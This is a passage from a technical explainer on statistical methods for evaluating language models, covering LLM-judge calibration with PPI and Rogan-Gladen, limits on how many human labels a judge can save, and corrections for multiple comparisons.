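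### Rankings of documents and models

Search engine scores raise a different problem because humans label individual documents, but the score is calculated for a whole query. One such score, *Precision@K*, is the share of the top K results that are relevant, averaged over queries. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) uses the query as the unit of analysis. The judge gives each of the K documents a probability of being relevant, and the method averages the precision over all $2^K$ possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant documents. For Precision@K, this average is the mean of the K probabilities. PPI++ then combines the judge's score for each query with the human scores for a few of them.

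Divekar tested this on ESCI, a set of shopping searches, with human labels for 30 queries and judge labels for 60,000. The standard error of Precision@4 fell from 4.45 points to 3.50 with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, and to 3.86 with the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku. Judging 3,000 queries worked almost as well as judging 60,000, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 30 human-labeled queries. In a live search system, the method used 100 human labels to rank two new versions and the existing one. A test on customers confirmed the order, though a random guess would get the order of three versions right one time in six. The top version raised daily sales by about 4%.

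Leaderboards based on human votes are harder to handle because websites often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare, so the votes are not a random sample of all possible comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to illustrate the need for more precision. In October 2026, the data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the leaderboard's top model.

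The method ranks models by *Bradley-Terry scores*. If model $i$ has score $\beta_i$, the probability that a user prefers it to model $j$ is $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)})$. The method corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the probability that the website would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of selection counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. The judge predicts votes for every pair on a large set of other prompts, and the human votes correct those predictions. Each pair of models has its own weight $\lambda$, so the method can rely on the judge for pairs where the judge predicts votes well and largely ignore it elsewhere.

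On large samples, the variance is never higher than with the human votes alone. The website must still choose some comparisons at random. Sargent and colleagues proved that, with an imperfect judge, the intervals become unreliable if this random share falls to zero.

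## When does the correction fail, and how many human labels can a judge save?

A corrected score still needs human labels, so a judge is worth using only if it reduces the number required. In the worked example, PPI++ combined 200 human labels with 5,000 judge verdicts to get an interval of ± 5.5 points. Reaching the same precision without the judge would have required about 313 human labels, so the judge saved a little over a third of the labelling.

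With unlimited judge verdicts, the saving depends only on $r$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. At the best weight, the verdicts remove a share $r^2$ of the variance, so $m$ human labels are worth

$$\frac{m}{1-r^2}$$

labels without a judge. In the example, $r^2$ is 0.375, and even infinitely many verdicts would make 200 labels worth only 320. Doubling the value of each label takes an $r^2$ of 0.5, and a tenfold gain takes 0.9.

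Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can beat this figure when answers are marked right or wrong and humans label a random sample.

### The factor-of-two limit

Their main result concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. That means the judge's verdicts match the truth no more often than the model's answers are right. If both figures are at least 50%, $r^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels. One version of the proof has four steps, with $\theta$ as the model's true accuracy:

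1. Replace each verdict with $g$, the share of answers with that verdict that are really correct. For instance, $g$ might be 0.98 for accepted answers and 0.3 for rejected ones. This never lowers $r^2$.
2. As a prediction of the true mark, $g$ has an average squared error of $\operatorname{E}[g(1-g)]$, and $r^2 = 1-\operatorname{E}[g(1-g)]/[\theta(1-\theta)]$.
3. Imagine a judge that accepts each answer at random with probability $g$. It is wrong with probability $2g(1-g)$, so the squared error in step 2 is half of this judge's error rate.
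4. If the original judge makes at least as many errors as the model, the imaginary judge does too, and its error rate is at least $1-\theta$. Substituting this into step 2 gives $r^2 \le 1-1/(2\theta)$, which is never more than one half.

The last line also implies a slightly tighter limit, a factor of $2\theta$. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and a judge rejects all of its wrong answers but also a ninth of its correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but it rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those rejections are mistakes. The factor is 1.8, the most that any judge with this accuracy could achieve.

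A judge can save more human labels if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues extended the proof to a judge that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the model, and the limit becomes $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes a fifth as many errors as the model could make each human label worth up to ten.

A judge can agree with the truth often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and has no bias on average, but $r$ is zero because its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct.

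A judge also saves few human labels when it marks true-or-false questions by answering them itself and the model is right wherever the judge is right. The judge then raises the value of each human label by at most 12.5%. The raw scores also rank such models in reverse order. If the judge is 80% accurate, a model that is 90% accurate scores 90%, while a perfect model scores 80% because it disagrees with the judge on every question the judge gets wrong.

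### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues computed the best possible factor for models from 2023 and 2024 on three benchmarks. On MMLU, it was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 judging chatbots on MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

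Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the factor stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and rose slightly above two for the weaker Llama 3 70B. Calculating the factor separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects changed little. It exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

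Newer judges can do much better on some tasks. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The judge accepted 897 of 980 correct answers and rejected 869 of 873 incorrect ones. This gives an $r^2$ of about 0.83, so each human label can be worth nearly six labels used without the judge. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded 147 answers that the judge first rejected and then accepted on a second look.

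The sixfold gain also depends on about half of the answers being wrong. If GPT-5 mini kept the same error rates on more accurate models, the formula would give:

| Model's true accuracy | Judge's agreement with the truth | Value of one human label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.5% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 93.9% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 92.3% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 91.9% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 91.6% | 1.1 |

As the evaluated model improves, a growing share of the answers the judge rejects are actually correct. A judge that does very well on average models may therefore save few human labels on the strongest ones, where expert labels also cost the most.

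### When Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues asked a related question about the Rogan-Gladen estimator. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, and judged answers are unlimited, the estimator beats the same number of human labels only when the model's accuracy lies within

$$\frac12 \pm \sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}}.$$

The range runs from 17% to 83% when $q$ is 0.9, and from 6% to 94% when $q$ is 0.95. Inside the range, $r^2$ exceeds one half, which Dorner and colleagues rule out for a judge no more accurate than the model. With such a judge, Rogan-Gladen never beats using human labels alone, but PPI++ can still save up to half of the human labels.

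Among the seven judges that failed this condition on Chatbot Arena, stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to meeting it. On AlpacaEval, which also compares pairs of answers, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about grading current ones.

Correction can also damage a ranking that was already good. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced the human ranking of six chatbots 86% of the time, but after a correction based on 10% of the comparisons, they did so only 46% of the time. The correction removed a fairly harmless bias and added a lot of noise. When the correction used 40% of the comparisons, the corrected ranking matched the human one in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw ranking.

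### When the mix of answers changes

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is unbiased at any sample size if the calibration set and the judged answers come from the same distribution. But an evaluator may label a calibration set once and use it for months while new answers arrive in batches. The share of correct answers in a new batch may be quite different from the share in the calibration set.

All the estimators in the previous section have the form $\bar Y+\lambda(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}})$, so one formula describes what happens to each of them. Let $\theta_{\text{cal}}$ be the share of correct answers in the population that the calibration set came from, and suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The expected error is then

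$$(1-\lambda J)\,(\theta_{\text{cal}}-\theta).$$

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a calibration set that is 75% correct, and new answers that are 50% correct:

| Method | Weight $\lambda$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | +25 points |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | +16 points |
| PPI | 1 | +10 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0 |

Rogan-Gladen's weight of $1/J$ makes it imprecise when the two samples match, but no other weight cancels the error caused by a mismatch. PPI++ does worse than PPI here because it relies more on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 10,000 simulations with the same judge, varying the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two samples' accuracies differed, while Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

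According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most corrections also assume that earlier results don't influence which items humans label. Unless the method adjusts for it, an evaluator breaks that assumption by sending humans more answers of a kind that has been failing.

### One calibration set for several models

Rogan-Gladen's robustness makes it tempting to label one model's answers and reuse the judge's error rates for every later model. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key supplied the true labels. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set. On the 717 biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B were:

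| Method | Calibration labels | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | – | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw verdicts | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | Both models' answers | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same total | Both, half as many each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, double total | Both models' answers | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

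The shared correction put Gemma far behind with high apparent confidence, although Gemma was actually ahead. The same reversal occurred with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

With shared error rates, the corrected gap is simply the raw gap divided by $J$. The correction can't fix a raw comparison that points the wrong way, and it makes the error larger, here by a factor of about 2.6. If an evaluator applies model B's error rates to model A, A's estimated accuracy is off by

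$$\frac{\theta_A\,(q_{1A}-q_{1B})-(1-\theta_A)(q_{0A}-q_{0B})}{J_B}.$$

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. According to the formula, the resulting bias in Gemma's score is about −46 points, which is most of the actual error of −52 points.

Even PPI++, which had separate labels for each model, overstated Gemma's lead, and three of its four intervals across the two judges missed the true difference. When $J$ is close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, so an unrepresentative calibration set makes its estimate inaccurate. All four intervals used the same split of the questions, so the three misses are weaker evidence against the method than three misses on separate splits would be.

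Fiedler recommends checking the judge's $J$ for each model and the difference $\Delta J$ between the two models, both with confidence intervals. These checks clearly showed a problem on biology, where Mistral Large's $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma and the interval for $\Delta J$ ran from −0.46 to −0.13. The interval for $\Delta J$ must include zero for the models to share a calibration, but that isn't sufficient. On mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead when the models were practically tied.

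$\Delta J$ can also miss a bias, because differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel. If the judge's sensitivity is 5 points higher for model A and its specificity 5 points lower, $\Delta J$ is zero, but with a $J$ of 0.5 the shared correction is biased by 10 points. Fiedler's engineering questions came close to this case, with Mistral Large's specificity 16 points lower for Gemma and its sensitivity 5.5 points higher. The interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points instead of 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem.

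These results are consistent with those of Lee and colleagues. Rogan-Gladen requires the probability of each verdict, given whether the answer is correct, to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues held those probabilities fixed and changed the share of correct answers, whereas in Fiedler's data the probabilities changed from one model to the other. Error rates may not carry over even to a new version of the same model, because its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which helps if length is what changes the error rates. Checking whether the error rates carry over requires labels for the new model, which reduces the number of labels saved.

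### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

Some evaluations only need a yes-or-no answer. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit $L$. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at least $L$, so a false positive means certifying an unsafe model.

The test compares the share of answers that the judge flags with an adjusted limit. Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags (its specificity, in the earlier terms) and $a$ the share of good answers it flags by mistake. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of

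$$L' = a+(t-a)L.$$

The evaluator estimates $t$ and $a$ from human labels on $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ good answers, then lowers the limit to allow for uncertainty. With $n$ judged answers and a 5% false positive rate, the model passes if the flagged share is below

$$L'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n}+L^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}+(1-L)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0}}.$$

Suppose the limit is 10%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of good answers, and there are 10,000 judged answers. $L'$ is 13.5%. If the true failure rate is 5%, a calibration set of 200 answers will contain about 10 failures, and the model passes if the judge flags less than 10.6% of its answers. The expected share is 9.25%. By the same normal approximation, the chances of certifying this model are:

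| Test | Chance of certifying |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 84% |
| Judge with estimated error rates | 79% |
| Judge with known error rates | Nearly 100% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues call it the "oracle gap". Judging more answers can't close it, because the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, but a better judge narrows it. If the judge flagged 95% of failures and only 1% of good answers, the chance of certifying the model would be over 99%.

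In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test outperformed a test using only human labels when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually detected safe models more often than this test did, but none matched the version of it that used known error rates. Feng and colleagues prefer their test mainly because it shows what kind of judge an evaluation needs.

Its false-positive guarantee is approximate. The proof limits the rate to 5% plus terms that shrink as the numbers of judged answers, labelled failures and labelled good answers grow, and those terms may not be small with only 10 labelled failures. If the judge flags all 10, the formula sets its detection rate to exactly 100%, but a judge that catches only 75% of failures would also flag all 10 about 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest exact Clopper-Pearson limits for such cases and warn against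 choosing the judge with the same labels used to calibrate it.

### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator who doesn't know a judge's error rates may still be able to rule out implausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict $t$ and $a$ to set ranges. Within those ranges, they estimate $t$, $a$ and the failure rate together by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable.

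The ranges are 75% credible intervals from the human labels, with a uniform prior. If the judge flags 9 of 10 labelled failures, the range for $t$ is about 71% to 94%. Wide ranges have little effect. Narrow ones reduce variance, but if they exclude the true value, they cause bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, the range for the false-alarm rate $a$ matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, a small error in $a$ causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in $t$.

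On two datasets, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains are roughly equivalent to 10% and 43% more human labels, and they were largest when labels were scarce. The proof by Dorner and colleagues covers only unbiased estimators, so it doesn't rule out such gains.

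The ranges come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no outside knowledge. The theory of Shen and colleagues covers error rates fixed in advance but does not cover this reuse of the data, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental. The method is better suited to getting a good estimate from few labels than to certifying a safety limit, where a small bias in the wrong direction matters more.

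### When the human labels are noisy

Human labellers often disagree, though these methods treat their labels as the truth. For *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two annotators with graduate training checked 100 pairs of papers in which a language model had found a dispute about whether an idea was new. They agreed on whether the dispute was genuine in 81 cases (a kappa of 0.62) but on its type in only 52, and the researchers dropped the type label. A third annotator then settled the disagreements without seeing the first two annotators' labels.

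If two annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 81% agreement means each is wrong about 11% of the time. A correction based on one of them would score a model with 95% true accuracy at about 85%, however many answers that person labelled. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong about 3% of the time, which would raise the score to about 92%. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the annotators share, and the correction can't detect any that the judge shares with them.

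Some apparent judge errors are human errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 80 cases in which an AI judge and a human disagreed, and attributed about a fifth of them to the human misreading the answer.

On harder labels, a judge may agree with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how chatbots changed their claims when users disagreed with them. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human, and 0.54 between two humans. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tested whether models give in to manipulative arguments, found 0.41 to 0.47 between the judge and humans and 0.40 between humans, though on only 30 items. Both papers take this as a sign that the labels are ambiguous. The judge could still be biased if it consistently leans one way, even when its kappa matches that of two humans who disagree in both directions.

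Subjective questions may have no single true label. Lee and colleagues suggest defining the target as a distribution of human judgments, such as the share of people who would accept an answer. Feng and colleagues suggest treating the true label as hidden and the human label as an imperfect measurement of it. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to human judges, so a majority vote of crowdworkers that is less accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

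## What happens when many hypotheses are tested on one dataset?

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent tests with a 5% threshold, and there is no real difference in any of them. The chance that none produces a false positive is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. The average number of false positives is one. With 60 tests, the example in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), the average is three.

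A *family* is a set of tests that statisticians consider together. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family.

### Where the tests come from

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. In Arawjo's example, a developer tries eight models with each of five prompts, which gives 40 combinations and 780 pairs. Metrics and subgroups multiply the count further, so comparing two models in 14 subjects on three metrics takes 42 tests.

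An analyst may decide after seeing the results whether to count unreadable answers as wrong, which metric to report, or where to set a cutoff. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing researchers, warns that the effective number of tests is then much larger than the reported number. Gelman and Loken named this problem the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. Two metrics, three ways to treat unreadable answers and two cutoffs allow 12 analyses. If their p-values were independent, the chance that at least one fell below 0.05 by luck would be 46%. The real figure is lower by an unknown amount, because all 12 analyses use the same answers.

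### Three corrections

Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with five older ones and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.20. Without a correction, four of the five differences are significant.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only 0.001 meets this threshold.

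Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed the threshold after each discovery:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Everything before it is a discovery.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, start from the other end:

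1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and give the one in position $i$ the threshold $0.05\,i/m$.
2. Starting from the largest, find the first p-value that is at or below its threshold.
3. That result and all those with smaller p-values are discoveries.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
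| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 (stop) | 0.03 |
| 0.034 | 0.01 | – | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | – | 0.05 |
| **Discoveries** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

### What each correction guarantees

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Each true null hypothesis has a probability of at most $0.05/m$ of producing a p-value below the threshold. The probability that at least one does can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most 5%.

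Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee. Suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires the smallest of the $m_0$ true nulls' p-values to fall below $0.05/m_0$, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's thresholds are never stricter than Bonferroni's, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values. Aickin and Gensler (1996) call Holm's method "uniformly better" for this reason in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*.

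The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the discoveries:

$$\text{FDR}=\operatorname{E}\left[\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{all discoveries}}\right],$$

where the fraction counts as zero if there are no discoveries. The reasoning behind it is simple. If analysts accept every p-value up to $t$, they should expect at most about $mt$ false positives. If $k$ results pass, the false share is at most about $mt/k$. The procedure chooses the most generous cutoff that keeps this estimate within 5%. In the example, a cutoff of 0.034 lets four results through, and 5 × 0.034/4 is 4.25%.

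That 5% is an average over many repetitions of the whole study, not the chance that any particular discovery is false. A result that barely passes is much more likely to be false than one with a p-value of 0.001. If every null hypothesis is true, any discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, the chance of at least one false positive can be far above 5%.

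The choice of correction procedure can change a paper's conclusion. *ProactBench* (2026) introduces three measures of how well assistants anticipate needs that users haven't stated. It tests the correlation between each pair of measures, including six existing benchmarks, across 16 models, for a total of 36 tests. Three of the six correlations between its Recovery measure and the existing benchmarks remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none does under Holm.

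### Tests that share questions

Tests on one benchmark are rarely independent. If model A happens to do well on the sampled questions, its leads over B and C both grow. If B happens to do well, A's lead over B shrinks while B's lead over C grows.

Bonferroni and Holm keep their guarantees when tests are dependent, because the chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the tests' individual chances, however the tests are related. Dependence only makes the corrections stricter than necessary. Suppose ten models are equally accurate and every pair of models has the same correlation between its scores. An evaluator who tests all 45 pairs without a correction has about a 63% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 90% for 45 independent tests.

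As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains in a review of statistical practice, the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works when tests are independent or positively related. An evaluator can't assume positive dependence when every model is compared with every other, because some pairs of tests move in opposite directions. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction works under any dependence, but for $m$ tests it divides each threshold by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$. With five tests the divisor is 2.28, and only one of the example's four discoveries remains.

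A *max-T test* takes advantage of the dependence by measuring it:

1. Compute a test statistic for each pair of models, such as the difference divided by its standard error.
2. Resample the questions, keeping all the models' answers to each question together, and subtract the observed differences so that the null hypotheses hold in the resampled data.
3. Recompute every statistic and record the largest, ignoring signs.
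4. Repeat thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for every pair.

For the ten equally accurate models, the max-T threshold is about 3.16 standard errors, while Bonferroni's is 3.26. The difference is small, equivalent to needing about 5% fewer questions. It grows when the tests are more strongly correlated. If all 45 tests were copies of one test, the max-T threshold would fall to 1.96, while Bonferroni's would stay at 3.26.

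The Romano-Wolf procedure applies Holm's idea to the max-T test by recomputing the threshold from only the remaining pairs after each discovery. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that such stepwise procedures control the family-wise error rate if each single step controls it and a simple monotonicity condition holds.

### How the corrections perform

Arawjo compared multiple-testing corrections for evalstats on simulated evaluations with 3 to 20 conditions (models or prompts) and 15 to 1,000 questions. The false positive columns show how often a method found any difference when all conditions were equal. Power is the share of simulations in which the method distinguished the truly best condition from all the others.

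| Method | False positives, right-or-wrong scores | Power | False positives, partial credit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between hypotheses. When three models A, B and C are compared in pairs and A and B differ, C can't equal both. At most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is then true, so the next threshold can be 0.05 instead of Holm's 0.025.

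The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ by only about two points in power, so the choice between them matters much less than the number of questions. Benjamini-Hochberg has the most power, but its low false positive rate in the table applies only when all the conditions are equal. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how models treat combinations of personal attributes, tested corrections on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but with much lower precision.

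Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer for fewer. On samples of ten questions from real benchmarks, Romano-Wolf's false positive rate was 7.8%. Romano-Wolf is also less reliable when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so Arawjo switches to Shaffer if any condition has fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones.

For confidence intervals, evalstats uses the Šidák correction, which replaces 0.05 with $1-0.95^{1/m}$, a threshold slightly higher than Bonferroni's. The corrected intervals are meant to contain all $m$ true differences at once in 95% of repetitions, but this works only if the underlying intervals are sound. Arawjo demonstrated this by comparing eight prompts for sorting support tickets, using repeated draws of 20 tickets from a set of 120. With Šidák-corrected bootstrap intervals, at least one of the 28 intervals missed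 its true difference in about 90% of draws. Some bootstrap intervals on small samples have zero width, and the correction can't widen them. With corrected Bonett-Price intervals, at least one interval missed in 0.6% of draws. These intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, but in 97% of draws of 80.

### The price in questions

A stricter threshold requires more data. With a two-sided threshold of $z_m$ standard errors for $m$ tests, the sample-size formula for paired comparisons implies that the number of questions grows by a factor of

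$$\frac{(z_m+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2}.$$

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold for p | Questions needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 2.1 |
| 780 | 0.00006 | 3.0 |

The number of questions needed rises steeply over the first few comparisons and then more slowly. The earlier comparison of two models with a 3-point gap needed about 1,300 questions, and it would need about 2,740 as one of 40 comparisons.

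Kotawala applied this correction to the 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the number of unresolved gaps rose from 11 to 14. Two of the three newly unresolved gaps were 2 to 5 points, and the third was larger. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models were unresolved both before and after correcting for nine comparisons. Correcting for all 45 pairs in the top ten would leave five unresolved, because detecting the 1.9-point gap between the fifth- and sixth-placed models would then take about 12,400 questions, and the benchmark has 12,032. Most leaderboard gaps are either large enough to remain significant after correction or too small to be significant without it.

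### What counts as one family?

Every correction depends on $m$, and no theorem says which tests belong together. Two papers from 2026 chose differently.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and tested for each set whether a statement's position helped predict a model's choices. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg separately to the 100 tests for each of 16 model configurations, which suits claims about one model at a time. About 95% of the tests were significant, so pooling all 1,600 would have changed little. Bonferroni would not have worked because it requires p-values of 0.0005 or less for 100 tests, and each p-value came from 200 random reshufflings, which can't measure probabilities much below 0.005.

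Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained models to stop adapting their answers to the user's opinion. They treated all 166 tests in the paper as one family, arguing that the false discovery rate is a property of all the comparisons a paper reports. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept 77 tests as significant, those with p-values up to 0.0228. Its guarantee allows for roughly four false discoveries among the 77 but does not identify them. Mytsyk and colleagues consider positive dependence plausible because the tests share questions and starting models.

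Under Benjamini-Hochberg, a larger family can be less strict, because strong results in one experiment relax the threshold for all the others. A p-value of 0.02 passed in the family of 166, but as the smallest of ten in a separate experiment it would have needed to be at most 0.005. An evaluator can therefore make a result significant by adding easy comparisons to the family. Suppose the smallest of 20 p-values is 0.04 and the other 19 are above 0.05, so none is significant. If the evaluator adds 80 comparisons with very weak models, all with p-values near zero, the 0.04 becomes 81st of 100, its threshold rises to 0.0405, and it passes.

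The original paper on the false discovery rate has the same ambiguity. In its example, Benjamini and Hochberg sorted 40 hypotheses from a trial of two heart-attack treatments into four families. In the family of 15 clinical outcomes, the reduction in mortality was significant, with a p-value of 0.0095 and a threshold of 0.013. If all 40 hypotheses had formed a single family, it would not have been significant unless the other 25 tests had also produced several small p-values.

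Benjamini and Hochberg suggest choosing the error rate according to how people will use the results. Family-wise control matters when one false positive would spoil the conclusion, for example when a company picks a single replacement from all the models that "significantly" beat its current one. The false discovery rate is enough when many results support an overall conclusion, or when the tests only screen candidates for a later study. The same reasoning suggests that tests belong in the same family if a reader would take any one of them as support for the same claim. Kotawala's safeguard is to define the family before looking at the p-values.

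### The case against routine correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the use of such corrections. They argue that a true difference is almost never exactly zero, so corrections guard against false positives that researchers rarely produce. In their view, the errors that matter are getting the sign of a difference wrong and badly misjudging its size. They also argue that corrections discard real findings. In their example of a program for premature infants at eight sites, seven effects were significant without a correction, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

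Their alternative is the partial pooling described earlier, which moves the estimates toward each other instead of widening their intervals. Suppose an evaluator compares two models in 20 subjects, each difference has a standard error of 2 points, and the true differences vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. Pooling multiplies each estimate by $w=\tau^2/(\tau^2+2^2)$, and a 95% credible interval excludes zero only if the original estimate is more than $1.96/\sqrt{w}$ standard errors from zero:

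| True spread between subjects, $\tau$ | An observed gap of 6 points becomes | Standard errors needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2 points | 4.4 |
| 2 points | 3.0 points | 2.8 |
| 4 points | 4.8 points | 2.2 |

The Bonferroni correction requires 3.02 standard errors in every row. Pooling is stricter than Bonferroni when the subjects are alike and more lenient when they really differ. Its threshold doesn't depend on the number of subjects. Pooling also reduces the exaggeration in estimates that stand out by luck.

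These arguments for pooling are strong when the comparisons resemble each other and the evaluator reports all of them, but weaker otherwise. Pooling relies on an estimate of the spread $\tau$ from the data, which is poor when there are only a few groups. Pooling also can't help if an analyst tries 20 metrics and enters only the best one into the model, because shrinking that result toward the average requires the other 19.

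A correction is also needed even if no true difference is exactly zero. If 20 true differences are tiny, each test has about a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the wrong direction. With independent tests, the chance of at least one such error is about 40%. Some differences in AI evaluation are about zero, such as the effect of adding a blank line to a prompt.

Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when tests are dependent, so Gelman and colleagues are wrong to write that it implicitly assumes independence. The complaint that it reduces power is fair, though Holm's and Shaffer's methods recover a little of that power while keeping the same guarantee. The objection that families of tests are arbitrary also applies to skipping the correction, which treats each test as its own family. If an evaluator publishes every p-value, readers can choose different families.

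### Deciding before the data arrive

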